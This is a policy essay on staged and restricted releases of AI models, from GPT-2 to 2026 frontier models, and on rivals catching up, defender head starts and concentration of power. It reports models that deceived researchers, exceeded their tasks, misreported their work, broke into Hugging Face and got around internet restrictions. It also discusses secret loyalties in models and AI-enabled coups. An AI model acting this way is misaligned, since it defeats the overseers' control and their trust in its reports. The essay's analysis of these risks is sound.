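GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could produce a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold this version because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan,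 2025), the company published a much smaller version and gave some news outlets a demonstration of the model.

OpenAI released the small version, with 124 million parameters, in February. It followed with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and released the full model in November. (It originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Meanwhile, approved partners studied the versions that were not yet public, as OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes.

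For the May decision, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build something similar, whether anyone was already misusing the smaller model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It admitted it was unsure about some of these factors. OpenAI didn't set a score that each version had to reach.

Research by OpenAI's partners gave it reasons to be careful. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, trained copies of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

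Machine-written text was also hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose that 1 in 100 articles on a website is machine-written, and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of both human-written and machine-written articles. In every 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so most of the flagged articles would have been written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, the bottom of the range OpenAI thought a working system would need, about 91% of the flags would be right.

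OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because it seemed only slightly more dangerous than what the public already had. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Comparing a new version with the last one makes sense because the last one can't be withdrawn. But a developer that only ever made this comparison could release a series of slightly more dangerous models without assessing the total increase in danger.

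OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The finding covers only the smaller versions, because the public didn't have the full model yet.

The restriction on GPT-2 protected people less as time went on. OpenAI had expected some researchers to reproduce the model and hoped to limit how many did so at first, but by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had succeeded. Some teams, including one at Hugging Face, chose to stage their own releases, but nothing obliged the others to do the same. In the thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which has a chapter on GPT-2, Shevlane describes the existing scientific field as an insecure footing for new kinds of governance. By November other developers had released larger models, so the delay was probably no longer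 keeping GPT-2's abilities from many people, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

Many language researchers had objected from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that AI research could only progress sustainably if researchers considered misuse.

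In hindsight, the critics seem to have been right about GPT-2 itself. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by then people could train a similar model for around $20 and that much larger ones were freely available. He quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2, on how easy it is to be right about the future but wrong about its timing.

But a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Brundage, the former OpenAI policy lead who defends the GPT-2 release, worries that people will draw the wrong lesson from it. According to Nolan, he wrote on X that OpenAI's later account of the release seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could hold a model back.

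### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company believed the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

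Approved organisations got access to the Claude Mythos preview through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a programme to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the initial group had nearly 50 organisations and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more. This made the group about four times as large, but the model was still not released to the public.

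InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic meant to keep Mythos Preview private, rather than eventually release it to everyone, and to use the findings in later Claude models. InfoQ also mentions a Reddit discussion about whether the restriction was marketing, in which people brought up GPT-2.

The claims about Mythos are easier to check than those about GPT-2 were. In 2019 OpenAI was predicting how people might use fluent text, whereas a software company can examine a reported flaw in its own code. Later evidence also supports the claims about Mythos's hacking ability, since a successor, Mythos 5, took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July incident.

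It's harder to tell how much the head start protected anyone. If partners find 1,000 flaws but fix only 100 before a similar model reaches the public, attackers can use that model to look for the other 900. The number of flaws partners fixed and the share of users who installed the fixes would measure this protection better than the number of flaws found.

Anthropic launched two new models about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company made Fable 5 available to all users and kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Within days, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models.

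On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way around the model's protections.

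Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check their nationalities. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day and cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that a developer can withdraw a hosted model after a broad release, and the withdrawal took about a day. The order behind it was about foreigners, but it caused American customers to lose access too. A hospital or bank that had built its work around one of the models would have had almost no time to replace it.

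The shutdown was temporary. AISI, a British body, was testing Mythos 5 in July, so at least some foreign access had resumed within weeks. By September Anthropic had a newer public model, Fable 5.1. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, so most customers must pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes to use it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1's did, but this figure doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 still blocks as many dangerous requests.

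### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI began a restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had approved under a recent executive order (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier releases, which went straight to the public.

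OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, so the restricted stage lasted 13 days. That was long enough for partners to find common faults and for OpenAI to fix some of them, but too short, by Solaiman's estimate, for a substantial study of the model's social effects.

The 20 partners could still have missed rare faults. Suppose each used the model 10,000 times a day, for a total of 2.6 million uses over the 13 days. If none of those uses led to a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per million, by the 3/n rule for clean records. At a billion daily uses, that would be more than 1,000 incidents a day.

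OpenAI moved even faster with GPT-6 Astra in September. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, says a limited number of organisations got the model first and paying ChatGPT subscribers would follow within days. OpenAI hadn't announced access for free users. A few days leaves little time to learn from the first users, so for most purposes this was close to an all-at-once release to paying customers.

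The exception was hacking. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests, such as writing working code to exploit a security flaw. It planned to gradually give vetted security specialists a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak.

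OpenAI checks who is asking because the request alone often doesn't reveal its purpose. A security specialist may write an exploit to prove a flaw is real, and a thief could use the same code to break in. Daybreak would also allow malware analysis and work on new ways to detect attacks, according to Стандарт. Astra's restricted stage therefore ended quickly for most of its abilities but continued for the most dangerous ones.

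OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never did. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Users had expected it to be much better at working without human help, which would have made these faults more serious because nobody would be watching each step.

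OpenAI described the problem more mildly. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The two accounts broadly agree on which behaviours were at fault but differ on whether the model was deliberately deceptive.

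This is the only one of the 2026 cases in which a developer's own tests are known to have stopped a planned release. It suggests that an internal gate can work even when the company has a strong commercial reason to continue. But it doesn't show how often such gates fail, because outsiders can't at first tell a faulty model that passes from a sound one.

It is also unclear how strict the gate was. GPT-6 Astra also overstepped its instructions in AISI's simulations, yet OpenAI released it and held back its successor. The two decisions may be consistent, because AISI designed those simulations to provoke the failure. To check, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the limit OpenAI applied.

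OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. Bloomberg says the company did so to establish stronger safeguards, and had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause. AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 could break into its hardest simulated network came out in December, after customers already had the model, though OpenAI may have known about it sooner.

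### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially limited it to a small group. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes Fairwind, a Google programme that vets cybersecurity organisations, restricts the model to approved teams within them, and forbids sharing or reselling access. That ban addresses Solaiman's concern that approved users may share their access, although a contract can only make sharing riskier for the user and can't prevent it.

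Google gave a general reason for releasing Gemini 4 Argon in stages. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Greek version of the announcement, says that safe release becomes a priority as models grow more capable, so Google was testing Argon with selected partners first. Thousands of Google employees were already using it for programming and research. Google said the next to get access would be paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, but gave no date.

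The wait was about two weeks. In mid-October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers worldwide, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google reported that the model had increased the code its AI agents submitted internally by more than 35%, while engineers had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. The second figure suggests that the code was fairly reliable. It doesn't help outsiders judge whether a criminal could misuse the model, which matters more when deciding whether to extend access from vetted security teams to the general market.

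Google kept Fairwind going after the wider release. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google planned to admit hundreds of new participants to the programme, and that vetted defenders get a version of Argon with specialised cyber capabilities. All three companies thus had a similar arrangement, with one version for paying customers and a stronger one for people whose identity and purpose they had checked.

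### What the cases can show

The table lists the cases in order. "Gate" here means any evidence or decision that determined whether access was widened, even if the developer didn't call it that.

| Model | Who had access first | Length of restricted stage | Gate | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Research partners had the full model; the public had smaller versions | 9 months | OpenAI's judgement, based on research, signs of misuse and rival models | The text was convincing and hard to detect; no strong evidence of misuse |
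| Claude Mythos Preview | Nearly 50 organisations, later about 150 more | From 7 April, with no public release planned | Anthropic's invitation | The model could find serious flaws in widely used software |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone for Fable; Glasswing partners for Mythos | Withdrawn on 12 June, days after launch; later versions available by November | US government order | A developer can withdraw a hosted model in about a day |
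| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners | 13 days | Government approval of each early customer | A government can take part in choosing the first users |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited number of organisations | Days for most abilities; longer for advanced hacking | Cyber safeguards, then checks on security specialists | A developer can release some abilities before others |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI staff | Never released | Internal tests | The model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work |
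| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected partners and Google staff | About 2 weeks | Google's testing with partners | Mostly how well the model worked |

None of these cases has a comparison group. Nobody can say what GPT-2's nine-month delay prevented, because no identical model was released to everyone in February 2019. The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was too weak to be useful to criminals, or that criminals used it without anyone noticing. The same problem applies to any launch in 2026 that passes without a known incident.

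Even a long run of launches without a visible disaster would be weak evidence that staged release works. Suppose that releasing a model all at once has a 20% chance of causing such a disaster, and that starting with a restricted stage either halves this chance or does nothing. A launch without a disaster is then 90% likely if the stage works and 80% likely if it doesn't, so each one multiplies the odds that stages work by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who began at 50% would be about 64% confident after five such launches. If the chance of disaster without a stage were 2%, the same five launches would raise their confidence only to about 51%.

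The cases are better evidence of what developers can do. Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide, and OpenAI cancelled one it had planned to sell. None of the 2026 models in the table had reached the irreversible stage that GPT-2 reached in November 2019, so their developers could still restrict access.

Developers could learn much more from the next restricted stage, with little extra effort, by choosing at random which new organisations get access first. Anthropic could have done this when it expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. Comparing how many serious flaws the early and late groups fixed before the late group got access would have given a direct estimate of how much the head start helped. Comparing the new organisations with the original partners is much less useful, because original partners such as Apple and Microsoft have far larger security teams than most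 of those that joined later.

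## Can a restricted stage last while rivals catch up?

A restricted stage protects people only until a comparable model is available elsewhere, and the developer can't choose when that happens.

A rival's closed model can catch up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But OpenAI could still control how people used GPT-5.5, so criminals gain much more when an open-weight model catches up.

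### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because Epoch recalculates its index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5% of those calculations. If the open-weight model's main score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. The average gap in score is 8 points, which is a little over six months of progress at the recent rate.

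Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. In July 2026 it put two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such simulations.

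Price also matters to an attacker who can make many attempts. AISI estimated that a long run of the simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models.

AISI didn't adjust its methods to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Nobody was defending its simulated networks, and hacking results don't measure how far behind these models are in biology. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking, but about six months behind overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the larger figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

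All of these figures compare an open-weight model with older closed models that it has already matched. A developer planning a restricted stage needs to know how long rivals will take to match its newest model, and that may take longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. The 3.4-month figure doesn't show when an open-weight model will reach 60. AISI similarly warns that its results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

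At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but the evidence that they did is mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. The Decoder describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI in which Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was also far behind the leading American models on attacks. A rival may therefore catch up with a restricted model at finding flaws well before it catches up at exploiting them.

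A restricted stage may itself slow rivals down. One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, which rivals can't do without access to the stronger model. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts for 16 million unauthorised exchanges. Rivals can still start distilling a model as soon as it is public.

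### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means giving defenders a new ability before attackers have it, so that defenders have time to repair weaknesses. Project Glasswing is the main example. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that Anthropic's partners were to scan and repair their own systems and open-source software that many others depend on. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits to use its new model. The blogger Zvi notes in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic also promised to report on progress after 90 days.

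This approach suits cybersecurity unusually well. Just Security points out that people can use a model that finds software flaws to fix them almost as easily as to exploit them, and that other risks may need a different response. A model that could design a dangerous virus would give defenders much less advantage, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software updates.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively.

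A simple example shows how much a head start might achieve. Suppose that an open-weight rival arrives five months after a developer finishes its model. The developer spends one month testing the model and then gives it to defenders, who repair 20% of the remaining weak systems each month. The share still exposed when the rival arrives is

(1 − 0.2)^(5 − 1) = 0.8^4 ≈ 41%

The share still unrepaired is (1 − r)^(L − T), where L is the lag in months, T is the number of months of testing and r is the monthly repair rate.

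| Change to the example | Months of repair | Weak systems still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 41% |
| Rival arrives after 4 months | 3 | 51% |
| Rival arrives after 7 months | 6 | 26% |
| Repairs start immediately | 5 | 33% |
| Defenders repair 10% a month | 4 | 66% |
| Defenders repair 40% a month | 4 | 13% |
| Nobody can repair 30% of the systems | 4 | 59% |

Doubling the repair rate helps more than delaying the rival by two months. To reduce the exposed share to 5% before the rival arrives, defenders would have to repair 53% of the remaining systems every month. At the original rate, they would need more than 13 months.

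A fix protects a system only once the owner installs it, and installation may be the hardest part. The blogger jyn points out that some critical systems can't be updated without an in-person visit or careful planning to avoid downtime. A patched version of Linux doesn't help a power company that still runs Windows Server 2012. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicts that organisations will fall behind as models find flaws faster, and cites Anthropic's view that securing critical infrastructure may take years.

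Publishing a fix can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study it to find the original flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could also do this with Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who publish fixes near the end of the head start may therefore leave users who update slowly worse off.

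### Why companies find it hard to wait

A company that holds back a model loses sales, while much of the benefit goes to other people. It may also doubt that waiting will achieve anything if its rivals do not wait too.

Suppose five companies could each release a comparable model without restrictions, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none has done so after four months is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If one company agrees to wait, the chance rises only to 19%. If four agree, it rises to 66%, and if all five do, the ability stays restricted. Each company that joins adds more protection than the one before. Real companies react to one another, so one release may make the next more likely.

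Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, used to commit the company to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable if a rival would overtake Anthropic during a pause. But if the top companies are close together, none of them has a significant lead, so a rule like this would never make any of them pause. They could avoid this problem if each promised to pause when the others did.

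Companies did pause some of their work later in the year, mostly in response to trouble with their own models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more work after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India.

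A company loses little of its lead in a short pause. Even if all its progress stopped for two weeks, it would lose only about 0.6 points on Epoch's index, compared with the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models. A company that accepts this loss to fix its own security might still refuse to pause for the months that defenders need.

Anthropic's Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies had thus made a firm promise only on the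 step that doesn't require anyone to slow down. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

### Is one company's restraint futile?

Some security experts think that restricting the best American models does more harm than good. SecureWorld's *Alert* relays an argument by Niels Provos, a security researcher, and Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls. They say that without a credible plan for comparable open-weight models, restrictions weaken American defenders and leave China to supply everyone else, but don't slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that most defenders can't use Mythos, while attackers can run a model that is nearly as capable where nobody is watching.

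Hugging Face's experience supports this complaint. Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards stopped American models from helping. But in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos warns against generalising from such successes, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

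Saxe's complaint is mainly a reason to admit more defenders to the restricted stage, which Anthropic could do without opening the model to everyone. jyn is as worried as Saxe about open-weight models but still supports limiting Mythos and Astra to approved users, and thinks banning them outright would take away defenders' best tools.

The futility argument also depends on whether the open-weight model is comparable. SecureWorld puts GLM-5.2 in the same range as Mythos at finding bugs, but CAISI found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If CAISI is right, the restrictions were still keeping stronger hacking capabilities from attackers that summer.

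A head start is useful even if a rival is certain to arrive. In the example above, suppose instead that everyone gets the model on the first day, without safeguards, and defenders repair 20% of the remaining weak systems each month. Each weak system is then exposed for five months on average. With the head start, 41% are still weak when the rival arrives, and if repairs continue at the same rate, average exposure falls to about two months. Immediate release would do equally well only if it brought in enough extra defenders to raise the repair rate to 49% a month.

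Restraint may also influence rivals. Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a similar release strategy. Z.ai later held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Nobody knows whether it would have done so without Anthropic's example. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's brief delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. At a repair rate of 20% a month, two weeks is enough to fix only about 11% of weak systems.

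By December 2026, OpenAI's pause was over, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved on to stronger models while still keeping the least restricted versions for approved users. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. In September, jyn thought this was likely within a year. Many hospitals and power companies will probably still be installing fixes when that happens.

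## Does restricted access concentrate wealth and power?

A bank that gets early access to a strong model to look for flaws in its own software may also learn to use the model for trading. When the developer releases the model to everyone, the bank keeps the money and customers it gained. Critics of restricted access fear that many such head starts will add up to a lasting concentration of wealth and power.

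### How a head start could last

Restricted access concentrates wealth and power only if four conditions hold. The approved group must have a model clearly better than anything other people can use, and enough computing power, staff and money to turn it into profit, faster research or political influence. The group's advantage must last after everyone else gets the model, and outsiders must be unable to notice what is happening and stop it.

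An example with invented numbers shows how the length of the stage matters. Suppose exclusive use of a model raises a company's output by 20% a year relative to its rivals'. After access widens, the rivals may close half the gap each year, or the gap may grow by half each year because the company has spent its extra profits on chips and staff.

| Exclusive stage | Lead when access widens | Three years later, if rivals catch up | Three years later, if the gap grows |
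|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 6 months | 9.5% | 1.2% | 32% |
| 2 years | 44% | 5.5% | 149% |

A restricted stage of two weeks, about the length of those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, makes little difference in either case. For longer stages, whether rivals catch up afterwards can matter more than how long the stage lasts. A six-month stage followed by a growing gap leaves a much bigger lead than a two-year stage after which rivals catch up.

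Repeated restrictions are harder to judge. If a developer holds back every new model for six months, each stage is short, but approved users are always six months ahead of the public, or about 7 points on Epoch's index at the recent rate. A regulator worried about power should therefore look at how far behind the public is over several years, as well as the length of each stage.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how market power could become political power. If a few companies supply the AI that banks, power grids and factories depend on, they could threaten to cut a country off, much like calling a national strike. Carvalho says this risk depends on how easily rivals can catch up with the best models. Most customers have an alternative as long as open-weight models are only four to seven months behind. But switching takes time, and Anthropic's shutdown in June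 showed that customers can lose a hosted model within about a day.

A company that controls access can also use it against competitors. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could have made its model secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that big technology companies grew thanks to the open internet, built closed businesses on top of it, and now want to do the same with AI.

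Governments may want the head start for themselves. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an American executive order that gives the government a "voluntary" preview of certain models before any other partner, with a classified threshold for which models count. One motive, Leicht suggests in *Cut Off*, is that an intelligence agency that knows of unfixed software flaws would like to learn which of them Mythos can find, so that it can use them before everyone installs the fixes. The agency would then be using early access to attack, although that stage is meant for defenders.

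Other countries have little say over who gets access. ORF Middle East points out that foreign institutions can't force a private American company to give them the access their own regulators think they need. These institutions can use Chinese open-weight models instead, which reduces their dependence on American companies but may leave them with weaker tools.

### The developer's own head start

The developer has the longest head start, because it can use a model before outsiders know it exists. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research. It kept Voice Engine, a speech model, internal for more than a year, partly to work on safety. A long internal stage gives the company an advantage even when it has good reasons for the delay.

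Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Companies now make money by selling access. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, a company may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling access, which would give its competitors the same help.

Suppose a company builds a model that lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast. In six months of exclusive use, the company does nine months' worth of research while its rivals do six. If the rivals then get the model, they can work at the same speed but are still three months' work behind. If the company has meanwhile built a better model for its own use, the rivals fall further behind.

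A rule that restricts outside access but lets the developer use the model freely could therefore widen this gap. Releasing the model all at once would shorten the internal stage but not eliminate it, because the developer still has to test the model first. To limit the developer's lead, a regulator would have to put conditions on internal use too.

That is difficult when outsiders don't know what is happening. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* says governments can't reliably find out which models a company uses internally, what those models can do, or whether the company follows its own safety rules. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, covers internal deployment, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says existing rules don't specify what companies must disclose about it. The paper proposes that companies publish summaries and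 give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors.

New laws may not always be necessary. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the US and the EU and found that "deploy" could usually be interpreted to include internal use. They want each company to have a board that oversees internal deployment, and tighter limits on which employees can use the most capable models and for what. Such a board could stop a rogue employee, but might do little to restrain the chief executive who appointed it.

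Some people doubt that a company could keep a big lead secret for long. In a discussion of *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power*, one reader expected the US government to demand access and some control if a company had models far better than those available to the public. That would end the company's monopoly, but only two powerful organisations would have access to the model.

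### Could a small group seize power?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which a few people use advanced AI to take over a country. People who plan a coup have always needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of doing so, a plot with 20 helpers has an 82% chance of staying intact, while a plot with 1,000 has almost none. AI that could replace most of the helpers would remove one of the main protections against coups.

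Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty that would take effect after the army or government adopted the model. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion or planning.

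Restricted access directly causes only the last of these. Opening a model to everyone wouldn't stop a president from building a loyal robot army, and a secret loyalty could survive in a model that millions of people use, although more people would have a chance to discover it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits for secret loyalties and rules on how governments may use AI, as well as giving several independent groups access to the best systems.

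Barak has a related worry about ordinary government work. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines AI tax agents in a data centre that would never leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to go after its opponents. He doesn't think training AI systems to refuse would solve the problem, because a model working on classified material has too little information about the outside world to recognise a power grab. He also doesn't want AI systems deciding when to leak state secrets. He would rather use AI to help people oversee the government.

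One reader of the coup paper added that a human coup could make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power and would have few people left to control them. If so, preventing coups and preventing loss of control are partly the same task.

None of this has happened, and nobody can estimate its probability with much confidence. The models that companies restricted in 2026 were good at hacking, which is only one of the abilities a coup would need. The argument supports building checks now more strongly than it supports releasing every current model.

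### The case for wide access

Barak thinks people can oversee powerful AI users only if they have powerful AI too. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive branch of the US government to adopt it, he says, so they may be unable to keep up if the executive starts acting at the speed of AI. He also wants journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models. An AI system can read far more documents than a human watchdog could, and an overseer can erase its memory afterwards, so it could safely see more secrets than a person could.

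Barak disagrees with people who say that a model can be too dangerous for the public but acceptable for the developer's own research or for national security. He argues that these are the riskiest uses. A fault in a model that trains its successor could carry over into later models, and a fault in a military system could kill people. Failures are also more likely to go unnoticed in a closed setting than when millions of people use the model. He argues that a company that can make a model reliable enough for those uses should also be able to make the model safe enough for everyone.

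This is a good argument about misalignment, but it also applies to a developer's internal use of a model. A developer that thinks a model is too unreliable for the public should hesitate to let it write the code for the next one. Models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The argument is weaker for misuse, because the public includes people whom no developer would hire. If one person in 100,000 wants to use AI to cause serious harm, a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none, but a service with a billion users would have 10,000. Barak accepts that a public model is exposed to different attacks, and relies on monitoring to make up for it. He says a North Korean intelligence officer might try a model that could only refuse, but would hesitate if the request could expose the whole plan.

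Developers can monitor use in this way only while the model is on their servers, so the argument supports wide hosted access much more than open weights. Monitoring also works less well against someone who uses a stolen account or doesn't mind getting caught. Barak works for a company that sells access to its models, though he writes in a personal capacity.

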